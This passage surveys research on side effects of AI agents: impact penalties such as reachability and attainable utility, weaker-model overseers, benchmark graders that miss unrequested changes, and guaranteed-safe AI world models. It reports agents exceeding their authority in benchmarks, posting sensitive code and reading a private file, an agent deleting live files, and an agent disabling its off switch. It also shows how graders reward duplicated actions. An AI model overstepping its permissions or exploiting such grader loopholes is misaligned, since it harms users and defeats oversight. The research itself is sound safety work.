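*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) starts from an agent whose model leaves out a side effect, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. It considers two remedies, learning from users' feedback and changing the surroundings to reduce the harm. In the server room, feedback would help only after somebody had found the spoiled vaccines, whereas moving the vaccines to another room would help immediately. Both remedies require a person to know about the storeroom.

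### Penalising lost options

An *impact penalty* is a term in an agent's objective that counts against changing its surroundings or its future options. Leike and colleagues built a simple test for such changes in 2017. An agent on a small grid earns a reward for reaching a goal, but a box blocks the way. The shortest route requires pushing the box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but a score hidden from the agent deducts points for leaving it stuck. The two learning programs they tested had no mechanism for respecting such hidden requirements.

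A simple penalty might charge the agent whenever it could no longer return to the starting state. But this charge is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead counted all the states that an action puts out of reach. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

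R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 and actions have certain outcomes, R is simply 1 when y is reachable and 0 when it is not. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

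Here |S| is the total number of states. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. A box in a corner makes more states unreachable than a box beside the path, so the agent takes the longer route. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is high enough.

The following year, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with *auxiliary goals*. These are extra reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to pursue. For an auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect over time if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts this penalty from the task reward:

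λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing, and pushing the box into the corner would reduce the second value to 2. The changes sum to 3 and the original values sum to 15, so the penalty is 0.2λ.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but in the box test five were enough. They explain that this works because goals tend to share requirements. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that avoids interfering with arbitrary goals will probably also avoid interfering with the goal its designers had in mind.

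AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue nearly every goal better than if it were shut down, and a penalty only on losses would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements.

### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor choice can reward strange behaviour:

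| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that have nothing to do with it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It misses delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues showed the first failure in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With a starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, because eating sushi is irreversible.

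The second failure, known as *offsetting*, appeared when the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell off the end. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In the server room, a planner that also controlled a heater might cool the room, collect its reward and then heat the room again.

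The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because the planner is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. But suppose the vaccines survive if the vent closes again within a minute. Opening the vent brings no penalty for the vaccines, because the planner can still save them. If the planner then waits, the vaccines spoil, but it again receives no penalty because the baseline for waiting is also waiting. Both groups dealt with such delays by simulating what would happen if the planner did nothing further after its action. This requires a model that includes the delayed effect.

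With these simulations, AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, which covered preserving options, avoiding damage, accepting shutdown, not offsetting and not interfering. A version without simulations failed the shutdown test. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the shutdown and offsetting tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used the same baseline and treatment of gains as AUP. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with either kind of penalty avoided offsetting and interference when the penalty used the stepwise baseline.

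They also noted that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, so a penalty measured against inaction would not count coffee the agent spills over the seats.

### The penalty for opening the vent

The server-room model is small enough to calculate relative reachability by hand. This calculation sets γ to 1 and uses the stepwise baseline. At the start, the planner can reach five of the eight states: the hot one it is in and all four in which the room is cool. Opening the vent puts only the hot state out of reach, because no action heats the room, so the penalty is 1/8. Closing the vent again adds no penalty. Running the cooler from the starting state puts three states out of reach, because no action in the table switches the cooler off either, so the penalty is 3/8.

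The penalty for the vent is 1/8 wherever the duct leads. It is also the lower of the two, so adding the penalty gives the planner another reason to choose the vent. The designer could try to improve the model of the building whose vent leads to the storeroom:

| Model | Penalty for OpenVent | Penalty for RunCooler |
|---|---|---|
| Original three fluents | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| With an action that stops the cooler | 1/8 | 1/8 |
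| With a fluent for the vaccines | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| With both | 3/16 | 1/16 |

The third row shows that naming the vaccines is not enough to protect them. Ruining them puts fewer states out of the planner's reach than getting stuck with a running cooler does, and the formula gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states, perhaps using human feedback, since people value some far more than others. Weighting would help once the model included the vaccines.

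AUP has the same limitation if its auxiliary goals depend only on the three fluents. The two buildings don't differ in those fluents, so the penalty would be the same in both, however many random goals were used. The gridworld agents could protect a box without being told to because its position was already part of the state. An impact penalty can therefore protect something the objective doesn't name, but only if that thing, or some trace of it, is in the information the agent uses to calculate the penalty.

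### Can sensors reveal an unnamed change?

By 2020, Turner and colleagues had tried AUP with images instead of a hand-made list of states. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each image of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent learned how well it could pursue this goal from different situations, then trained on its real task with the penalty.

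The reward never mentioned the green cells in the game. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
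| Build, while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting image, protected green cells better than AUP in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

These results are good evidence that a penalty can reduce side effects that nobody listed, but they are much weaker than a guarantee. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects fell but did not disappear. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The theorem in the 2019 paper proves that the learning procedure converges, but it does not limit the trained agent's side effects.

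A similar agent would protect the vaccines only if a sensor registered the change, the compressed image preserved it, and the agent learned that opening the vent causes it. Learning this may require ruining some vaccines in training or in a realistic simulation. An ordinary camera could easily miss the change, because a vial that has got too warm may look just like a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals do not reflect.

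A thermometer in the storeroom would register the heat, but the room will cool down again later. AUP deliberately charges little for reversible changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states within k steps in either direction, its ability to pursue any goal differs between them by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, as in the SafeLife experiments, and k = 2, this is about 2 out of a maximum of 33. An agent that could cool the storeroom again within two steps would receive only a small penalty for heating it, even though the vaccines would stay ruined.

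An auxiliary goal such as "have usable vaccines ready for tomorrow's clinic" would work much better. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a few goals related to the agent's work might be enough in complicated surroundings. The designer would still have to think of the clinic, but could use that one goal to protect the refrigerator, the labels and the delivery van without listing them.

### Penalties for language-model agents

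The choice of vocabulary is less restrictive for agents based on language models, because a language model can mention a storeroom that no designer listed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents through evaluations. One is ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. Other systems act while the agent is working. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A rule like POLAR's could still let the agent open the vent, since a vent is easy to close. Designers also can't count on agents to ask, since none of the trained variants tested in the same paper had learned to ask which contact the user meant when a task was ambiguous.

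Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP more directly. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be smaller language models or anything else that gives an action a numerical score. The main agent proposes several actions a and rates how useful each would be, U(a). One option is always a safe baseline a₀, such as doing nothing. If qᵢ(a) is the score from overseer i, the penalty is

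Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the result was, and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss the user will tolerate and η sets how quickly the system adjusts. A loss above α raises λ, which makes the next choice more cautious, and a loss below α lowers it.

This gives a guarantee that the original AUP lacked. Let λ* be a value high enough to make the system choose the baseline in every situation. After n steps, the average loss is at most

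α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, which must not exceed λ* + η. Suppose that λ* is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 5%. The limit is 16% after 100 steps and 5.11% after 10,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires a baseline that never causes any loss, a way to observe the loss, and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from the baseline.

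Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as theft and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, 21.5% of steps involved avoidable violations when there was no penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty. But each overseer had instructions to watch for a particular kind of harm, and the loss counted violations from a fixed list of categories. The experiment therefore shows that weaker models can restrain a stronger one from named harms, but it does not test whether they can do so for unnamed ones.

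In the server room, an overseer with a floor plan might well object to opening the vent, and one without a floor plan might at least ask what is on the other side. But the guarantee covers only losses that the system observes. If nobody checks the storeroom, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ by 0.005, which makes it slightly less cautious the next time it could open the vent. Overman and Bayati add that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

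## Do automatic checks notice when AI agents change more than they were asked to?

A penalty based on observed losses works only if something detects those losses. The programs that grade AI agents often confirm that the requested change happened without reliably checking everything else, although software ought to be the easiest place to check. A payments app, for example, keeps every request in a database. A program can copy the database before an agent starts work, copy it again afterwards and list all the differences, which nobody can do for a storeroom.

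### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized, and builds 286 test tasks from them. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

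Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0% against 21.6%), though this doesn't prove that consulting the user was the reason.

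Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 also included an overstep. A grader that checked only for completion would have given all 1,209 full marks. One that checked only for direct harm would also have missed many oversteps, since 36.6% of all oversteps occurred in tasks where the overstep did no direct harm.

The tasks are based on situations in which agents had already overstepped, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers also counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance for each task, so the figure leaves out anything else an agent did without permission.

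### A payment request sent twice

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the programs that decide whether an agent's run succeeded on two benchmarks. Abrich calls these programs verifiers, but "grader" is clearer here because they run tests and don't prove anything. AppWorld is a collection of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by calling functions. WorkArena consists of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform where companies keep records such as IT incidents.

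The audit worked like this:

1. Take the benchmark's own correct solution and make one edit. The edit leaves out some work, writes a wrong value or adds a change that nobody requested.
2. Run the edited solution from a fresh start.
3. Before the grader sees the result, inspect the saved state with separate queries.
4. Call the grader. If it passes the run and step 3 found the wrong effect, count a confirmed false pass.

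The third step matters because some edits turn out to be harmless. In AppWorld, for instance, liking a song twice caused no more recorded writes than liking it once. The check there compared counters that go up whenever a run adds, updates or removes a row in a database table. In WorkArena, it read back the saved record and compared the fields.

| Edit | Runs graded | Rejected | Other passes | Confirmed false passes |
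|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld: last write repeated | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena: missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| WorkArena: extra field filled in | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

In the 33 other passes, the repeated write did not increase any counter. In the nine, the edit left out a field whose default value was already correct. So the graders caught every confirmed omission or wrong value, and all 42 confirmed false passes involved an unrequested change.

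Three of AppWorld's six came from a task in which the agent requests money from coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each owe $20, and the agent sends Cal's request twice. The test puts the new requests into a lookup table with one entry per person, so Cal's two requests become one entry. The table then shows $20 each for Ana, Ben and Cal, as expected. The other three came from a task that adds songs to a queue. That test compares sets, which don't record how many times a song appears.

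These tests did include part of a frame condition. They checked which database tables had changed and that the agent had not edited or deleted any existing request. But the table of payment requests has to change for the task to succeed. Once a table is allowed to change, an agent can add any number of rows without failing the tests, unless the postcondition counts them. Modifies clauses in program proofs have the same limitation, since they protect only what they don't list.

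Abrich repaired the tests by making them count what the agent added. The new dinner test requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the new song test requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. In one of those 13 runs, however, the agent had started playing music as well as adding songs to the queue, and neither version of the test detected it.

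The six false passes count as two findings, because each faulty test covers three variants of one task. Abrich also wrote the edits after reading the graders' source code, so the audit does not estimate how often graders are wrong. In AppWorld, Abrich tried only one kind of extra change, repeating the last write. Abrich reports similar results from Sun (2026), who altered the final states of correct runs in three benchmarks. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes.

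Agents also send duplicate requests when no one has planted the error. Among the baseline runs that AppWorld's makers released in 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those repeated an identical call. All 29 failed, so none received undeserved credit, but they were attempts at tasks other than the dinner task. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task and calculate rewards only from the tests. An agent in training would therefore receive the same reward for a run with the duplicate request as for the correct run. Abrich did not train an agent to find out how often this would happen.

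### A warning that disappears with the page

WorkArena tries to detect unrequested changes. Its form grader reads back the fields that the task names, while a script in the web page monitors the other fields and sets a flag if one of them changes. A run with the flag set gets no reward. However, the script stores the flag in the page, so the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled in.

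Those 36 runs cover only 12 fields on two of the four forms. Abrich had scheduled 84 comparisons, but the other 48 gave no usable result because either a configuration check failed or the page did not accept the extra value.

The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the grader after every step, so Abrich tried the same 12 fields with a check after each entry:

| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Runs | Result |
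|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Rejected |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | Rejected |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | Full reward |

Abrich's explanation is that a browser reports a change to a drop-down menu at once, but reports a change to a text box only when the user leaves the box. If the text box comes last, the user leaves it by clicking the submit button, and the page and its flag then disappear. In two runs, however, the flag survived submission. A repaired grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

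### Comparing the whole state

Instead of repairing tests one at a time, Abrich suggests a single check that compares the whole final state with the expected one. A run would pass if

changes(before, after) = changes(before, expected)

Each side lists every record added, removed or updated, and duplicates count separately. In the dinner example, the left side has four new requests and the right side has three, so the run fails even if nobody thought to test for duplicates. The check would also catch the agent that started the music, as long as the player's state was recorded.

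An ordinary grader passes any side effect its designer forgot to test for. If the grader instead checks every change against the expected ones, forgetting to list a legitimate change makes correct runs fail, and somebody will probably notice. According to Abrich, at least two benchmarks already work this way: τ-bench compares the database with a goal state, and Agent-Diff rejects any change outside the expected ones. Abrich adds that the comparison could serve as an impact penalty during training.

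The method has drawbacks. Record numbers and timestamps differ between correct runs, so the designer has to tell the grader to ignore them. Each exemption could hide a real side effect. If the grader ignored all notifications because their wording varies, it would miss the extra one sent to Cal. Many tasks also have several good outcomes. If a user asks for any free table on Friday evening, the designer has to describe every acceptable booking.

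Comparing final states also misses anything the agent changes and then restores. For file tasks, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the final files with the originals but also logged commands and file operations.

### Asking a language model to look for side effects

Many agents work on websites whose databases the grader cannot read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader for this situation, which uses a language model to judge a run from the agent's actions and screenshots. The model first writes scoring criteria from the task alone, then scores each criterion using the screenshots most relevant to it.

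Nobody can list in advance every way a task can go wrong, so the grader makes a separate pass to look for side effects that the criteria did not cover. In one example, the user wanted to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part, and the agent added the part to a shopping cart. The criteria did not cover this, but the grader found it in the separate pass.

The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with human judgements on two sets of runs. The grader wrongly accepted 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other. Two earlier graders, using their original models, wrongly accepted between 22% and 60%. The new grader also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people considered successful.

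These figures cover every kind of failure, including invented answers and wrong products, so they don't show how well the side-effect pass works. Abrich cites a less encouraging result from another benchmark, AgentHorizon, where the best judge at spotting bad side effects, GPT-5.5, identified them in only 24.1% of the 232 runs labeled as having them.

### Two paths to the same files

Grading an agent's run after it ends is too late to prevent irreversible changes. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's claim that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes. The claim came from a Reddit post that is no longer online.

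According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. One of its jobs, rebuilding a test environment, involved Windows directory junctions, which give a folder a second path. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

Suppose the real files are in C:\project\data, and C:\test\data is a junction that leads there. The two paths are aliases, like two pointers to one memory cell, so an agent that deletes C:\test\data\prices.csv also deletes C:\project\data\prices.csv. A rule that the agent may delete only files whose paths begin with C:\test would allow this. A safer rule would check where each path leads, or have the agent remove the junction without touching the files behind it.

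Comparing the test folder before and after would have shown only the deletions the agent intended. Comparing the whole disk would have revealed the missing files, but only after they were gone. The agent also damaged the project's Git repository, which stored its earlier versions, and SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable. WorkArena had a milder version of this problem because submitting a form could erase the evidence of an extra change.

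The original state must therefore be stored where the agent cannot alter it. For changes that are hard to undo, the agent could work on a copy, and a program could compare the results with what the user approved before applying them to the real files. The copy must be complete. A test folder with junctions to the original folders may look like a copy, but the agent can still change the originals through the junctions.

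### Predicting what an action leaves alone

Another option is to have a language model predict the effects of an action before the agent takes it. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tried this on standard planning problems, such as moving crates between depots. They gave the model an English description of what each action requires and changes. After each action, the model wrote out the state of every object, which became the starting point for the next action.

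Working step by step often helped a great deal. In one domain, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects rose from 45.5% to 91.3%. But in another domain, its accuracy at tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that that domain's descriptions, which listed every connection between locations, were too long for the model to handle well.

A review of the wrong answers found that models sometimes changed the states of objects unrelated to the action and sometimes failed to change the states of objects it affected. The review did not measure how often these mistakes occurred, and the models used, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

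But even a low error rate can add up. Suppose a state contains 200 facts and a model copies each unchanged fact correctly 99.9% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes one step without a copying mistake about 82% of the time, but completes 19 steps, the longest sequence in the tests, without one only about 2% of the time. A STRIPS planner never makes this kind of mistake because it leaves unlisted facts alone.

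A designer could combine the two methods by having the model list only the changes and having ordinary code carry everything else over unchanged. That would prevent copying errors, but it would again assume that the list of changes is complete. If an agent mistook a junction for an ordinary folder, it would list only the deletion of some test files, and the code would then predict that the live files would be untouched.

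### Effects outside the record

Even a perfect comparison covers only what the software records. In one of the authorization tests, the user asked for a sales-style target figure that was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Reading a file does not change its contents, so comparing the files before and after would not reveal the problem. A log of the agent's actions would show what it had read.

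If the agent that posted sensitive code on a forum had deleted its reply a minute later, the forum's visible posts would be the same as before, but anyone who had copied the code would still have it. A log would show that the agent had posted and deleted something, but not who had read it in between.

In the server room example, comparing all the control system's readings from before and after the plan would also miss the ruined vaccines if the storeroom had no sensor.

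## How do proposals for guaranteed-safe AI handle what the model leaves out?

Some researchers would stop an AI system from acting until a verifier has proved its plan safe in a model of the world, rather than check records afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They knew that such a proof covers only what the model describes, so they made the model's coverage part of their definition of guaranteed safe AI.

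### Completeness as a requirement

Under their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It must meet three criteria:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or something comparable.
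3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates them.

A model *over-approximates* a system when it allows every outcome that can occur and some that can't. For example, if a vent takes four to six seconds to open, the model might allow two to ten seconds. A plan that is safe for every opening time in the wider range is also safe for the actual one.

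Reiter assumed that the list of effects was complete, whereas the third criterion of Dalrymple and colleagues requires the designer to make sure of it. This is a good requirement, because anyone who calls a system guaranteed safe is then claiming that its model omits nothing relevant. But the verifier works inside the world model, so it can establish the second criterion but cannot test the third.

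The word "relevant" also limits what the criterion requires. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The server room specification covered only the heat, the vent and the cooler, and the model had a fluent for each. The certificate therefore had no gap under the third criterion, even though the vaccines were ruined. If the specification had also protected "property elsewhere in the building", the duct would have been relevant, and omitting it would have been a gap. So the criterion protects the vaccines only if the specification covers them, by name or under a broader heading.

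### Six kinds of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column below applies their ranking to the server room:

| Level | World model | When it would reveal the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Never explicitly |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | If its training taught it about such ducts |
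| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | If somebody tests it with a model of the storeroom |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | If an auditor asks where the duct leads |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | If somebody supplies the layout of the building |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Always, though hardly any physical plan would pass |

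Level 5 suits claims about a program's own output, such as that a list comes out sorted, which can be true whatever the program's surroundings. Level 4 depends on the physics dispute described earlier, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even with perfect physics, some facts, such as those about human cells, would have to be inferred from observations.

Observations help only if the competing models predict different observations. Suppose a designer starts with a 5% probability that the duct leads to the storeroom, and the system learns from a year of control panel readings. If both models of the building predict the same readings, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 5%. A single reading from a thermometer in the storeroom could change it a great deal.

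Another footnote shows how doubt about the model could weaken the guarantee by a known amount. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan provably satisfies the specification for n steps, then the plan should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. In the server room, ε must be at least as large as the chance that the designer has missed something about the duct, and the proof doesn't include an estimate of that chance.

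The paper's advice on specifications has a similar limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want every specification to be one that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to such a system, but like the planner that stops at 25 °C, it may still choose the vent. The paper also discusses conservative specifications, which rule out some safe behaviour to exclude unsafe behaviour. One example requires that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, which would be hard to reconcile with having it cool a room.

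### Credal sets

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle two kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty comes with a probability, such as the chance that a motor jams. *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that nobody can justify a particular probability. A designer who has lost the floor plan may have Knightian uncertainty about the duct.

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that can represent both. It is usually convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. A plan passes only if the chance of harm is acceptable under every member:

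max over all P in the set of P(harm | plan) ≤ limit

Suppose that "harm" means spoiled vaccines, the limit is 5%, and the designer has two models of the building. In the street model the duct leads outdoors, and in the storeroom model it leads to the vaccines. Running the cooler carries a small risk in both because it might trip the circuit that keeps the storeroom cold. The numbers are invented:

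| Plan | Street model | Storeroom model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close the vent | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Run the cooler | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The verifier doesn't need to check averages of the two models separately, because the chance of harm under an average always lies between the values in the two columns. It rejects the vent and accepts the cooler. If the designer deletes the storeroom model, the worst case for the vent falls to 0.1%, and the verifier, still reasoning correctly, accepts the vent too.

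A single weighted average would be less cautious. If the designer gives the storeroom model a weight of 5%, the chance of harm from the vent is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 4.6%

which is within the limit. The vent fails only if the weight is above about 5.5%, so the decision depends on a number that the designer had no good way to choose. With a credal set, the designer has to decide only whether to include the storeroom model at all. That is a real advantage, but somebody must still think of the storeroom.

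### The price of covering more

A cautious designer might try to cover every omission at once by adding one variable for the condition of everything outside the model and letting it take any value after each step. The vaccines might then be ruined after any step, whether the vent opens, the cooler runs, or the planner does nothing for a minute. The worst case is therefore 100% for every plan in the table, including doing nothing, so none of them passes.

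Adding models to a credal set never helps a plan pass, because the maximum over a larger set is at least as high. The designer has to choose a set somewhere between the street model alone, under which the vent passes, and total havoc, under which no plan passes.

To get the cooler approved again, the designer must limit the havoc with facts about the building, such as that the cooler's waste heat leaves through a sealed pipe to the roof and that the cooler has its own electrical circuit. These facts state what the cooler leaves unchanged, so the designer is writing frame axioms again. One broad fact can replace many narrow ones, since a sealed pipe keeps the heat out of every room it passes, whatever people keep there. Somebody still has to inspect the pipe, but if they forget, the result is now an unapproved plan rather than a room of spoiled vaccines. Total havoc gives a world model the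 same cautious default that OpenJML gives a method with no modifies clause.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest using *nondeterminism*. The world model lists the things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. For example, if a technician might prop the storeroom door open or leave it shut, the verifier checks both cases.

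Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a commenter there asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A set of actions that is sure to contain whatever the technician will do also contains smashing the cooler, so no plan that needs the cooler can be certified. A narrower set is more useful, but it relies on an assumption about the technician. This is hardest for an AI that talks to people, because the model must then cover whatever they might do in response to what the AI says.

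### Will some model in the set expose the harm?

Dalrymple proposed an earlier version of the idea, the *open agency architecture*, in an online draft. People would first write a formal world model with the help of AI, mostly by consolidating existing science. A powerful optimiser would then search for a plan inside that model, and a separate check would compare the plan with a formal specification. The model would be the optimiser's only source of information about the world.

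Dalrymple's plan depended on the hypotheses that people could understand a world model accurate enough for the job, and that a list of features they also understood would be enough to secure humanity's survival. Each feature's score could be at most zero, and catastrophe would be unlikely if all the scores stayed near zero. The plan was to limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, much as laws do, rather than to encode everything people value.

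The AI researcher Nate Soares summarised part of the proposal using a standard test case, in which a powerful AI must put strawberries on a plate, shut down, and do nothing else. The requirement to do nothing else is a frame condition on the whole world. As Soares understood it, the designers would interpret their world model as a convex set of probability distributions. The hope was that for any plan with a hidden harm, at least one model in the set would represent that harm in terms the specification covers. The plan would then fail in the worst case, as the vent does in the table above.

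The set must also allow some useful plans to be certified. Pure worst-case reasoning includes the possibility that the random motion of air molecules carries all the heat in a building into the storeroom, though physicists can calculate that the probability is negligible. A credal set can include such known probabilities while leaving open where the duct leads.

Soares thought that much of the work was in finding sets that are both wide enough and narrow enough, and asked for a toy example where this succeeds. Dalrymple agreed that one should be possible. Soares also warned that the search for a plan would put adversarial pressure on the theorem. A strong optimiser looks for plans that score well in every model, and a plan can score well by doing damage that none of the models represents.

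Convexity does not help with this, because if every model in a set gives a harm zero probability, so does every average of them. Averaging also can't add vaccines if no model includes them. The hope therefore depends on the models that people and their AI assistants put in at the start. Dalrymple expected any false hypothesis in the plan to become apparent before deployment, and the project to flop without causing a catastrophe. That seems optimistic about omissions, since nothing about the server-room certificate looked like a failure.

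Soares expected a successful toy example to involve a milder kind of optimisation. One suggestion is to penalise a plan for each fact it enforces beyond the specification. A plan that cools the room and stops anyone from ever switching the cooler off would then score worse than one that only cools the room. But harmless plans also enforce many extra facts. Keeping the servers cool, for example, also keeps a company's website running and its staff at work. To excuse these facts while penalising the others, a designer would again have to say which changes matter.

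The penalty also misses the harm from the vent plan. If a plan enforces a fact only when the fact is true in every model, the vent plan does not enforce the ruin of the vaccines, because they survive in the street model. The worst-case limit rules out the plan, but without a storeroom model, neither the limit nor the penalty would count against it.

### The critics and the replies

The two most substantial public criticisms that Ammann identified in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* came from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's main objection was that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. One of his examples was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out errors in a design for one of the lander's computer systems. The proof did not cover the landing or a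 short circuit in the computer. By one analysis Dickson cited, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

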